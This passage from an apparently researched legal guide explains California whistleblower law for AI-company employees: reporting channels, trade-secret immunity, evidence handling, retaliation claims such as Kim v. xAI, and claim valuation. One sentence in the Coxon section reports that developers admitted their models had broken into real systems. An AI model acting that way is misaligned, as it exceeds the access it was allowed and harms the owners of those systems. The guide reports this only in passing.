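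Congress or California could pass a narrow rule protecting employees who answer questions about an evaluation from the evaluator that the developer hired, as long as the evaluator must keep trade secrets confidential. The rule would cover what Korbak says he was fired for. It might not cover Signal chats with Greenblatt, even though Redwood had been inside the company, because a six-day visit doesn't authorise every later conversation. The trade-secret objection to this rule is weak because the developer has already decided to trust the evaluator.

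Until such a rule exists, an employee whose job includes talking to evaluators should ask for written instructions on what she may share and through which channels. These wouldn't give her whistleblower protection, but they would help her show that she was doing her job and make an accusation of misconduct harder to sustain. An evaluator with bargaining power could also insist, before it starts work, that the developer promise not to punish staff for answering its questions.

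An employee who wants an outside expert's opinion on a worrying result is safer going through her lawyer than messaging the expert herself. If the lawyer hires the expert to help the lawyer understand the evidence, attorney-client privilege can cover conversations with the expert. The lawyer still has to be careful with trade secrets, because the federal immunity for disclosing them to an attorney doesn't clearly extend to an expert the attorney consults.

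OpenAI also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The lesson of both episodes for OpenAI staff is that asking an outside researcher for comments, a common practice among scientists, can get them fired.

### The press

The law protects employees least when they talk to journalists. The First Amendment doesn't restrain private employers. In 2011 the federal appeals court for California held that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Boeing had fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. The auditors argued that a news story might prompt Congress or a regulator to act, so telling the paper was a way of telling the government. The court rejected that argument and upheld the firings.

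Federal civil servants have more freedom than private employees, because their whistleblower statute generally protects disclosures to anyone unless a law specifically forbids them. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting security on flights to save money. Congress could have given private employees the same right, but AI developers' trade secrets would make such a bill much harder to pass.

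California's shield law stops courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source, but it doesn't prevent the source's employer from searching its own systems, asking who had access to a document or, as at OpenAI, calling people into meetings about their phones.

Lawyers who advise clients not to talk to reporters should also tell them what they may lose by following that advice. After Vox published OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, the company backed down within a week, while the complaint to the SEC about the same agreements has had no publicly known result. A newspaper also made the warnings about monitoring widely known, after executives had dismissed them and OpenAI had left them out of its reply to Congress. The press is sometimes the most effective recipient, and an employee can reasonably decide to accept the risk. Her lawyer can reduce that risk by having her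 report to an agency first and tell the reporter only her opinions and facts that are already public, but the company could still fire her for the interview.

### Resigning and then speaking

Jacob Coxon avoided that risk by resigning from Anthropic, which he announced on X on 8 September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that some people who work on AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

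Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quotes a House Democrat calling for Congress to act "with urgency". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. That probably overstates Coxon's influence, since both companies had admitted over the summer that their models had broken into real systems. CBS News also carried a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who stood by an AI warning in testimony. The title doesn't name the witness, who is most likely Coxon.

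The former employee may be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, but California's whistleblower statutes would hardly apply to his posts. He told the public rather than an agency or a manager, and he described a reckless race between companies more than a particular violation or danger. He didn't need the statutes' protection to keep his job, because he had already resigned. Someone who resigns usually can't sue for wrongful termination unless the company made working conditions intolerable.

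A former employee needs to know which promises she has made. Anthropic told its staff in 2024 that it would not enforce its old non-disparagement terms, which makes criticism safer for people who leave it. Someone who has worked at two developers may still be bound by two confidentiality agreements. A former employee is much safer saying that her company is reckless than describing the unreleased test that convinced her. Coxon's posts, as reported, were mostly opinion and general description.

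If a company sued over such posts, a California court could dismiss the case early under the state's anti-SLAPP law, which is meant to stop lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues. To avoid dismissal, the company would have to show that its claim had some merit, and it would normally have to pay her legal fees if it failed. A claim that she had revealed secrets she had promised to keep could still go ahead, because people can sign away some of their freedom to speak.

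Testifying before a legislative committee is safer than posting online, because a witness generally can't be sued for defamation over relevant testimony, and threatening a witness to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime. A subpoena gives her a further defence, since she can argue that she had to answer. If she volunteers confidential details without one, the company could accuse her of breaking her contract. A lawyer whose client has been invited to testify may therefore ask the committee to subpoena her as well.

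Two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon's post. They took a greater legal risk than he did, because the company could still fire them. They might have some protection under a California law that forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, since calling for slower AI development is arguably political. Courts have read that law fairly broadly, but it is unsettled whether it covers employees who criticise their own company's product. The two would have a stronger claim to protection if they argued for a law that binds every developer than if they said Anthropic's next model is unsafe.

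## Handling documents, devices and conversations

Even if the law protects an employee's report, she can still become a defendant because of how she gathered her evidence. If she emails files home, records a meeting or deletes a chat, the company may have grounds to sue her, and some of these acts are crimes. Lawyers therefore prefer to speak to a client before the client collects any evidence.

### From the first call to a filed report

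An employee's first call to a lawyer should come from a phone or computer that the company doesn't own or manage. In 2011 a California appeals court held that emails an assistant had sent her lawyer from her work computer weren't privileged, because the company had warned staff that it might monitor their accounts. The judges compared sending the emails to talking loudly with a lawyer in the employer's conference room with the door open. A personal phone that runs the employer's device-management software carries a similar risk.

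Asking a chatbot before a lawyer is also unwise. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that privilege didn't cover what a fraud defendant had typed into Claude about his case. An AI developer's employee might also be using a chatbot whose logs her employer keeps.

The firm checks for conflicts of interest before the prospective client describes her problem. She gives only the names of the company, the managers involved and perhaps the company's main investors. If the firm already works for one of them, it can turn her away without having learned anything sensitive.

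The lawyer for Ines, the tester in the waterworks example, will probably ask her to write a dated account from memory, at home, and address it to the lawyer. She would record what the test showed, when she ran it, who read her report and how each manager responded, and separate what she saw from what she heard. Writing from memory avoids a dispute over copied files, but the account can still contain trade secrets, because California law protects memorised secrets too. So Ines can leave out the prompts that got the model to answer.

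She can also list the relevant documents for an agency to subpoena, without copying them. She shouldn't open files she doesn't need for her work, because the company may log who opens them and ask her why.

The best argument for an employee copying documents is that the company might destroy the evidence. Her lawyer can ask an agency to order the company to preserve its records, and anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation risks up to 20 years in prison. Neither fully removes the risk, because an agency may take weeks to act.

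If the law lets a whistleblower choose among several agencies, a lawyer would usually favour one that can demand documents and has staff who can understand them.

Ines could sign the report, or her lawyer could file it without naming her. Investigators could then send questions through the lawyer, whereas they often can't reach the author of an unsigned letter. But attorney-client privilege doesn't always cover a client's identity, and the report's contents may identify her. Anonymity can also make a later retaliation claim harder, because Ines would have to show that the company knew or suspected she had made the report, and the company could deny it. Her lawyer should keep proof of what they filed and when.

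### The trade-secret immunity

Federal law gives some protection to an employee whose report has to include a trade secret. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers disclosures made in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She can't be held civilly or criminally liable for such a disclosure under any federal or state trade-secret law. She may also put the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal. The immunity covers any individual, including contractors such as Marcus, the red-teamer in an earlier example.

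Under the federal trade-secret statute, employers must mention the statute's whistleblower immunity in confidentiality agreements signed or updated since May 2016, or refer in them to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees under the statute from an employee whose agreement lacks both, so a lawyer reading a client's contract will look for either one.

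Because the immunity applies only to trade-secret law, the company can still sue for breach of contract or fire the employee. The immunity also expressly doesn't cover unlawful access to material. The section doesn't mention foreign officials, so an employee in California who sends a secret to the European AI Office can't rely on the immunity.

The immunity does not necessarily end a lawsuit early. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's suit against an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The judge treated the immunity as a defence that the employee had to prove, and nobody had yet established what was in the documents or how he planned to use them.

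For AI workers, the most serious limit on the immunity is the phrase "violation of law". The immunity would probably apply if Ines gave the attorney general the waterworks result to show that the sales director's letter to a state agency was false, but probably not if she gave it only because it frightened her. The law firm Troutman quotes Senator Patrick Leahy, who supported the provision, describing it as protection for people who report a suspected violation. Nothing in his description suggests that Congress was thinking about dangers that break no law.

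California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if it involves no violation of law, but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets, as worded, doesn't cover such a report. An employee has a good argument that a disclosure authorised by state law isn't misappropriation, but no court appears to have ruled on it. The immunity would be easier to claim if the report also concerned a related violation, such as a breach of the company's safety framework.

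A first meeting with a lawyer raises fewer difficulties. If an employee suspects a violation and asks the lawyer whether she is right, she is investigating it, so the immunity probably covers what she tells the lawyer in confidence. If she only wants to know whether she may criticise the company, she does not need to reveal any secrets.

### Employees who take documents

Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, believed the bank was breaking the law and reported it to the SEC and the bank's main regulator. He also emailed bank files to his personal account, printed customers' account details and downloaded files to a USB drive. He sent his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers because he feared the bank would destroy the evidence.

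In 2015 he sued the bank for retaliation. The New York Times reported the suit the next day, and the holding company's shares fell 30 per cent. The bank then sued him for breach of contract and computer fraud, among other things.

In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California considered whether the bank could enforce Erhart's confidentiality agreement. Under California law, she asked whether the public policy of protecting whistleblowers "clearly outweighed" the reasons for enforcing it. Those reasons were substantial and included protecting trade secrets and customers' privacy. She considered each of Erhart's actions separately. The table draws on her order and on two law firms' summaries, one by Outten & Golden (2017) and the other *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (Money Laundering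 News, 2017).

| What the bank objected to | Could whistleblower policy excuse it? |
|---|---|
| Giving information to the SEC and the bank's regulator | Yes |
| Taking files | Possibly, so the claim could go to trial |
| Emailing his mother and using his girlfriend's computer | Yes, if a jury found it reasonably necessary |
| Giving information to the press, which he denied doing | No |
| Putting confidential information in his public lawsuit | Yes, if it was reasonably necessary |

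The judge had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Erhart, so she decided only that he could argue most of these points at trial. In 2022, more than six years after he sued, a jury awarded him $1.5 million.

According to Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, he kept his defence for taking the files partly because he said that each document related to a specific allegation he had reported and that he had properly opened them all for his work.

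Employees who took large amounts of material have fared worse in court. In Cafasso v. General Dynamics (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a woman who had copied about 11 gigabytes of her employer's data. The court saw "some merit" in an exception for whistleblowers but found that she had taken far too much, too indiscriminately, to qualify for one. In 2007 a federal court in Virginia, applying California law, said that whistleblowing didn't entitle employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of proprietary documents. But in 2012 a federal court in California sided with people who had taken only documents relevant to an alleged fraud against the government.

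Courts look at how much material the employee took, whether she had proper access to it, how closely it relates to the suspected violation, who received it and whether she needed to take it at all. She will find it harder to show that need if she could have given an investigator a document's title instead of the document itself.

Erhart's partial success may not carry over to AI workers. His documents were evidence of suspected violations in a heavily regulated industry. An AI tester's files might reveal how to build a competing model or how to get dangerous instructions out of it, which gives a court more reason to enforce the confidentiality agreement. If the danger she reports involves no violation of law, her public policy argument is also weaker.

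Erhart also deleted files from his company laptop. He said he wanted to make it harder for the bank to trace what he had given the regulator, according to the *Erhart Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2016). The bank made the deletions part of its lawsuit. A departing employee who wipes a work laptop to protect personal photos could face a similar accusation, so her lawyer should ask the company how to remove the photos.

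### Weights, security details and government secrets

An employee almost never needs to copy a model's weights to show that the model is dangerous. If she copies them and somebody steals them from her laptop, she may have created a worse danger than the one she wanted to report. The same caution applies to passwords, unpatched security flaws and instructions for making a weapon. Priya, the security engineer in an earlier example, could tell the attorney general which system is badly protected and why it matters, then ask for a secure way to send the details.

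Trade-secret theft is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must show, among other things, that the person intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. A tester who sends a result only to the attorney general has no such purpose. If she keeps the file and then joins a rival developer, prosecutors may doubt her explanation. Economic espionage, which involves benefiting a foreign government or its agents, carries up to 15 years and doesn't require an economic benefit.

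In March 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who had copied AI secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He was not a whistleblower, but when a security team sees an employee uploading confidential files to a personal account, it can't tell from the upload alone what she plans to do with them.

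Export law can apply even if nobody steals anything. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in San Francisco can count as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, and the immunity in section 1833(b) does not cover it. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes charges over shipments of Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department published controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, then announced in May that it would rescind them. Because the rules can change this quickly, a lawyer has to check the current ones before a client sends technical files abroad or takes them on a trip.

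An employee on a classified project could commit a crime by discussing her concern in detail with her own lawyer, because most employment lawyers have no security clearance. She can tell the lawyer that the concern involves classified work and ask where to report it, without giving details. Such concerns usually go to the inspector general of the agency that runs the project, whose office has cleared staff and secure rooms.

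### Secret recordings

Federal law generally lets people secretly record conversations they take part in, but California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation unless everyone agrees. An employee who wants a record of a meeting is better off writing down what people said as soon as it ends.

Recording other people's conversations is more serious. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. According to the complaint, on 30 September OpenAI found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a conference-room television (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

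The complaint accusing Alfozan of bugging an OpenAI conference room doesn't say what he planned to do with any recordings. His lawyer's motion for release said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond in November. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that prosecutors then asked a court to return him to custody. The charge remains unproven, and none of these reports describes him as a whistleblower. An employee who bugged a meeting room to expose a safety problem could still face the same charge.

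### When the company investigates

A company that suspects a leak may call an employee into an interview with little notice. If its lawyers give her an Upjohn warning, which states that they represent only the company, she should take it literally. She can ask for time to consult her own lawyer, although the company may refuse.

Once the company's lawyers know that an employee has a lawyer for the matter, professional rules forbid them to question her about it, or to send somebody else to do so, without her lawyer's consent. Her manager may still talk to her on his own initiative. If she answers, she has to be truthful, since a lie would give the company a reason to fire her that is separate from her report.

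Employers can generally search the laptops and accounts they provide, but personal phones are different. Section 980 of California's Labor Code limits when employers can ask for employees' personal social media, which the section defines broadly enough to include text messages and email. A company investigating misconduct may still ask for material it reasonably believes is relevant, if it uses that material only for the investigation or a related proceeding. This exception mentions content but not passwords, so an employee has a good argument that it doesn't let the company demand an unlocked phone. This could matter to the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 after asking to see their phones and Signal chats.

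An employee's phone may also hold messages to her lawyer, a government agency or a doctor. If the company asks for the phone in a meeting, she can decline to hand it over and say that she will preserve everything and that her lawyer will respond. The lawyer might then offer the relevant messages and withhold the privileged ones. The company may fire her anyway, and a court might later have to decide whether its request was lawful.

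### Disappearing messages

Setting chats to delete automatically is usually lawful until a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. From then on, both sides have to keep evidence that might be relevant to it.

Pable, an employee of the Chicago Transit Authority, found a security flaw in August 2018 that let people post false public alerts. He reported it to his supervisor, Haynes, who tested it by posting an alert on another city's transit system. In October the agency put both men on leave and told them to expect interviews. Pable contacted two lawyers and told one in writing that he thought the agency was looking for a reason to fire him. On 2 November, the day of the interviews, the two men met to discuss them, and their Signal conversation disappeared. The agency fired them, and Pable sued as a whistleblower. In October 2019, he set later messages to delete 24 hours after the recipient read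 them.

Pable first said that his copy of the old conversation had vanished when Haynes deleted his own. After a Signal executive denied that this was possible, Pable said he had specially configured his app. His lawyer then gave the agency a copy of Pable's phone that the lawyer called complete. It held 0.2 gigabytes of user data, while a second copy held 25 gigabytes. According to Berman, who wrote about the case for an electronic-evidence group, the lawyer had limited the first copy by keyword and date.

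The trial judge dismissed the case permanently, and the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal in July 2025. Pable had to pay about $37,600 and his lawyer about $112,300. No court decided whether the agency had punished Pable for reporting the flaw.

Yeary, who writes for a blog about defending product manufacturers, calls such a dismissal the consequence of "choosing deception over disclosure". That fairly describes what the judges found, but the rule is also hard on people who start using disappearing messages because they fear their employer. The Chicago court's decision doesn't bind courts in California, though federal courts there apply the same rule on lost electronic evidence.

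The appeals court found that Pable's message to the lawyer, together with his knowledge of the coming interviews, was enough to create the duty to preserve evidence. An employee who calls a lawyer because she expects to lose her job may therefore already have that duty. Her lawyer should tell her on that first call to turn off automatic deletion, keep her old phone if she replaces it and leave existing chats alone, including embarrassing ones. If the lawyer later gives the company only part of the phone's contents, he or she must say so.

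The company may eventually get to read an employee's texts with colleagues about the dispute, so she should stop sending them. If she needs to compare recollections with a colleague, their lawyers can arrange it.

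## Bringing a retaliation claim

A developer that fires an employee usually cuts off her access to her laptop and accounts the same day, and it may offer her severance pay in exchange for a release of claims. Her lawyer will normally tell her not to sign yet, because signing could waive her retaliation claim. They then work out how long she has to file and whether the claim belongs with an agency, a court or an arbitrator.

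### Deadlines and where to file

| Step | Usual deadline after the firing |
|---|---|
| Labor Department complaint under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 180 days |
| Charge to the National Labor Relations Board, for employees who acted together | Six months |
| Complaint to California's Labor Commissioner | One year |
| Claim for the civil penalty under section 1102.5 | Probably one year |
| Lawsuit for wrongful termination in violation of public policy | Two years |
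| Lawsuit for damages under section 1102.5 | Three years |

SB 53 sets no deadline for filing a retaliation claim. California's general three-year limit for claims created by statute probably applies, but a careful lawyer would file within one year.

The Labor Commissioner investigates retaliation complaints free of charge, and the employee doesn't need a lawyer. The commissioner can order the company to reinstate her and repay lost wages. Investigations can be slow, though, and the employee has little control over them. She may instead go straight to court, where she can ask for a jury and for damages for emotional distress.

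California's state courts are usually better for employees than federal courts because nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case there, while a federal jury normally has to be unanimous. A company can often move the case to federal court if the employee is from a different state.

### The burden of proof

Claims under section 1102.5 and SB 53 follow the same two steps. First, the employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence (meaning it is more likely than not) that her protected report was a contributing factor in the punishment, though it needn't have been the main reason. Second, if she succeeds, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence (meaning it is highly probable) that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report.

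Suppose a jury decides that a report by Priya, the security engineer in earlier examples, contributed to her firing. The jurors also think there is a 60 per cent chance that the company would have fired her anyway for missing deadlines. Priya wins, because the company had to show that this was highly probable, and a 60 per cent chance is not enough.

Some courts used to require employees to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for the manufacturer PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mis-tint slow-selling paint so that the company wouldn't have to buy it back from a shop. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, citing poor sales, and a federal judge ruled for the company because Lawson hadn't shown that this reason was a pretext. In Lawson v. PPG (2022), the California Supreme Court held that employees suing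 under section 1102.5 don't have to show pretext, so Lawson could win even if his sales really were poor.

The US Supreme Court removed a different obstacle in Murray v. UBS (2024), holding unanimously that whistleblowers suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act don't need to prove retaliatory intent. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, said traders had pressed him to skew his reports in their favour. He told his supervisor, and the bank fired him. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury hadn't had to find that UBS meant to retaliate. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a manager who fires a whistleblower because her report made a client uncomfortable breaks the law even if he feels no hostility towards her.

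Lawson binds courts that apply section 1102.5, and Murray binds those that apply Sarbanes-Oxley. SB 53 uses nearly the same wording as both statutes, so a court applying it would probably follow the two decisions. Neither decision helps an employee whose report was not a protected disclosure, or who can't show that the people who fired her knew or suspected that she had made it.

A claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy is harder to prove than the statutory claim. The employee has to show that her report was a substantial motivating reason for the firing, and the company doesn't have to prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence. Lawyers usually bring both claims because the public policy claim can lead to punitive damages.

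### When the company gives another reason

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026, after she had taken a leave of absence. She had opposed its decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. Landymore and TechSpot both reported that OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denies the allegation and doesn't appear to have sued.

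If she brought a retaliation claim, she would first have to show that her objection was a protected disclosure. Under section 1102.5, telling managers that the feature would break a law on protecting children might qualify, but telling them only that it was a bad idea wouldn't. SB 53 was already in force, but sexual content falls well outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI would then cite the discrimination accusation as its reason for firing her, and many juries would take that seriously because an employer has a legal duty to deal with discrimination. OpenAI would need to prove that it would have fired her over the accusation even if she hadn't opposed the feature, but not that she had discriminated against anyone. It could therefore defeat her claim even if the accusation was false, provided it had investigated honestly and treated other executives the same way.

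Her lawyer would look for evidence that it hadn't. The lawyer would ask when the colleague complained, whether anyone encouraged him to, whether OpenAI had given a lighter punishment to someone facing a similar accusation, and whether the person who decided to fire her also wanted the feature launched. A company that relies on its own investigation as a defence usually has to hand over the file, even if its lawyers did the investigating.

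The burden of proof matters most in a case like this, because if a jury thought the accusation and the objection had both played a part but couldn't tell which was decisive, the employee should win. If one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 proved that a protected report had contributed to the firing, OpenAI would face the same standard over the "breach of trust" it cited.

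### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. His law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed his allegations in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), and no court has tested them yet.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. After a promotion that December, he reported to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. Kim says he repeatedly warned Ba and others that Grok, the company's chatbot, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He says he also asked for stronger tests and for training to make Grok refuse dangerous questions, and that Ba told him "AI safety is useless".

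In the summer of 2025 Kim moved to the safety team full-time. He says he found that Grok systematically discriminated against some racial groups, and that in August he sent a written report to the legal department and Ba received a copy. On Friday 12 September he updated Elon Musk on the project, which he planned to present to xAI's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, according to Kim, Ba told him that the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim called Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. Kim says Hendrycks told him later that night that Ba kept changing his reason for the firing.

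xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have given its side publicly, and there is no public sign of a ruling.

Kim can't use SB 53 because it wasn't yet law when xAI fired him. Under SB 53, he would have had a good argument that he was a covered employee, and his warnings about biological weapons would have fitted the definition of catastrophic risk if he had reason to expect enough casualties. He also wouldn't have needed to name a law that xAI was breaking. Section 1102.5 requires him to name one, and this is probably the weakest part of his case.

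Kim's lawyers cite a federal ban on distributing information about making weapons. The ban applies when the distributor knows that the recipient intends to commit a violent crime, and xAI will surely say that it had no such knowledge about Grok's users. They also cite a California provision that AI systems "should" not discriminate, but xAI could answer that this is a statement of policy rather than a binding rule. The consumer-protection theory looks stronger. Kim says he believed that xAI was misrepresenting Grok to customers as safe and unbiased, and a false claim about any product can be illegal. Written evidence that he raised this concern at the time would help him a great deal.

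Whom Kim told also matters. Ba and Musk had authority over him, and the head of the legal department could presumably investigate. Hendrycks was an adviser, so complaints made only to him may not count. The August report is therefore Kim's best evidence of a protected disclosure.

His case looks better on causation. The company fired him one working day after he spoke to Musk and within weeks of the written report. A jury has reason to doubt all of a manager's explanations if he changes them. Kim's second claim, under section 98.6 of the California Labor Code, may also help because the law presumes retaliation if the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of protected activity. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence of a lawful reason.

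Hendrycks would be an important witness, but xAI's lawyers would try to show that he is biased because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president shortly before the suit. His account could still be right, and Kim says Hendrycks objected on the night of the firing, long before Kim became president.

Kim's third claim is wrongful termination in violation of public policy. The fourth, under California's unfair competition law, adds little, because that law generally lets private plaintiffs recover restitution but not damages. In the fifth, he alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. California courts are reluctant to let at-will employees challenge a firing this way, but they have left open claims that a company fired someone to avoid paying what it owed. xAI would reply that it didn't yet owe him the unvested shares.

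Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) notes that after the firing there was a worldwide uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. The uproar may make a jury more sympathetic to Kim, but it can't show why Ba fired him.

### Arbitration in practice

Kim has asked for a jury. If he signed an arbitration agreement, xAI could try to move the case to a private hearing. SpaceX tried this with eight employees who had signed such agreements, after firing them over an open letter about Musk's social media posts. On 10 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let them stay in court, according to *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration* (Santiago, 2026).

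The eight relied on a federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid forced arbitration. The judges ruled two to one that an employee only has to allege harassment, without first showing that the allegation is detailed enough to survive a motion to dismiss. They also held that the law covers retaliation for opposing alleged harassment, so the whole case stayed in court. The dissenting judge warned that anyone could now escape arbitration by calling a dispute sexual harassment.

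The ruling won't help most AI safety whistleblowers. A researcher fired for reporting a false safety statement has no harassment dispute, and a lawyer may not invent one to avoid arbitration. SB 53 doesn't ban forced arbitration either, and the federal law that favours arbitration would probably override such a ban.

Arbitration is usually quicker than court, and an employee who wants another job in the industry may welcome the privacy. But she gives up a jury trial, gets less access to the company's documents and can rarely appeal. Unlike her, the company may also appear before the same arbitrators again. When a claim involves rights that employees can't waive, California's courts require safeguards in arbitration, including a neutral arbitrator, enough access to evidence, a written decision and the same remedies as in court. They also require the employer to pay the arbitrator.

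Because the hearings are private, other employees seldom learn about them. One claim against xAI became public only through xAI's suit against OpenAI for poaching staff, including a senior finance employee. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its reply to the court that he had left because he refused to take part in unlawful activity at xAI, and had recently filed an arbitration demand saying so. As xAI's opponent, OpenAI had an obvious interest in giving this account, and people outside the arbitration cannot easily check it.

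An employee who signed an arbitration agreement can still complain to the Labor Commissioner, who didn't sign it and isn't bound by it. She can also take a Sarbanes-Oxley claim to court.

### The exchange of evidence

In court, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This stage often takes a year or more, and it is when most employees find out whether they have a case. Priya's lawyer would ask for the messages in which managers discussed firing her, drafts of the termination letter, her performance reviews and the records of colleagues who had missed similar deadlines. A judge can order both sides to keep trade secrets confidential, so the company can't withhold a relevant test result merely because it is sensitive.

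The company can question Priya too and, if she claims serious emotional distress, ask for some medical records. If it discovers that she copied files, even to strengthen her case, it can argue that it would have fired her for that as soon as it found out. In California this usually doesn't defeat the claim, but it can rule out reinstatement and cut off lost pay from the date the company found out, which may make the claim worth much less.

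The company will then probably ask the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. Employers have found such rulings harder to get since Lawson's case. If there is enough evidence that the report contributed to the firing, the company has to show that any reasonable jury would find it highly probable that it would have fired her anyway.

### What a court can order

An employee who wins can recover lost pay and benefits, including equity, and damages for emotional distress. A court can order the company to take her back, although judges often award future lost earnings instead when the two sides can no longer work together. Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and someone senior must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. Ba's position as a co-founder might satisfy the last condition in Kim's case.

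Both section 1102.5 and SB 53 let a court order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. If the company wins, neither law lets it recover its fees from the employee, though she may owe it some court costs.

Each violation of section 1102.5 also carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000, which since 2024 has gone to the employee. A company just big enough to count as a large frontier developer takes in that much about every ten minutes. LawAI points out that the penalty won't deter a developer of that size, but that damages from a lawsuit might.

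An injunction may help more than these other remedies because it can come early. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a covered employee can get temporary relief if there is "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation has occurred, a much lower standard than at trial. The company can't suspend the order by appealing. Section 1102.5 has similar rules for other employees. If a court ordered the company to keep Priya employed while the case continued, her equity would normally keep vesting.

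An employee bringing a retaliation claim shouldn't count on a court order to protect her job. The order can't stop the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct, and a judge may hesitate to restore her access to model weights if the company calls her a security risk. Paid leave might be a reasonable compromise.

### What a claim is worth

Early employees of successful AI developers can have far more at stake in shares than in salary. xAI said in a 2025 lawsuit that one of its first engineers had sold about $7 million of shares shortly before he left, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

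Suppose the company fires Priya when she earns $400,000 a year and has $6 million of unvested equity, due to vest evenly over three years. She finds a new job after 18 months at the same salary. Her lawyer thinks a jury would believe that she would have stayed for two more years, and so estimates her lost equity at $4 million. Her new employer gives her $1 million of equity that vests in the same period, which reduces the loss to $3 million. These figures are invented.

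| Part of the claim | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost salary | $600,000 |
| Lost equity | $3 million |
| Emotional distress | $200,000 |
| Legal fees the company would have to pay | $1 million |
| Total if she wins at trial | $4.8 million |

Equity makes up almost 80 per cent of Priya's own losses. Doubling the share price would add $4 million to her claim, compared with only $600,000 for doubling her salary.

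The two sides will therefore argue mostly about the equity. The company may say that she would have left sooner, that she couldn't have sold shares in a private company, or that the shares should be valued on the day it fired her rather than at a later, higher price. Each side will hire an expert. A recent tender offer or a stock market listing makes the price easier to prove.

Now suppose Priya has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Her lawyer's contingency fee is 40 per cent of any recovery at trial, or a third of an earlier settlement. The lawyer also pays $150,000 in expenses, which Priya repays only if she wins. A win would leave her with $2.73 million and a loss with nothing, so a trial is worth about $1.09 million to her on average. A settlement of about $1.68 million would leave her with the same amount after the lower fee and $30,000 in expenses.

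At trial, the company has a 40 per cent chance of having to pay $4.8 million, which averages $1.92 million, and it will spend perhaps $1 million on its own lawyers whether it wins or loses. A trial therefore costs it $2.92 million on average. Any settlement between $1.68 million and $2.92 million is better for both sides than a trial, and most people would accept somewhat less than the average to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

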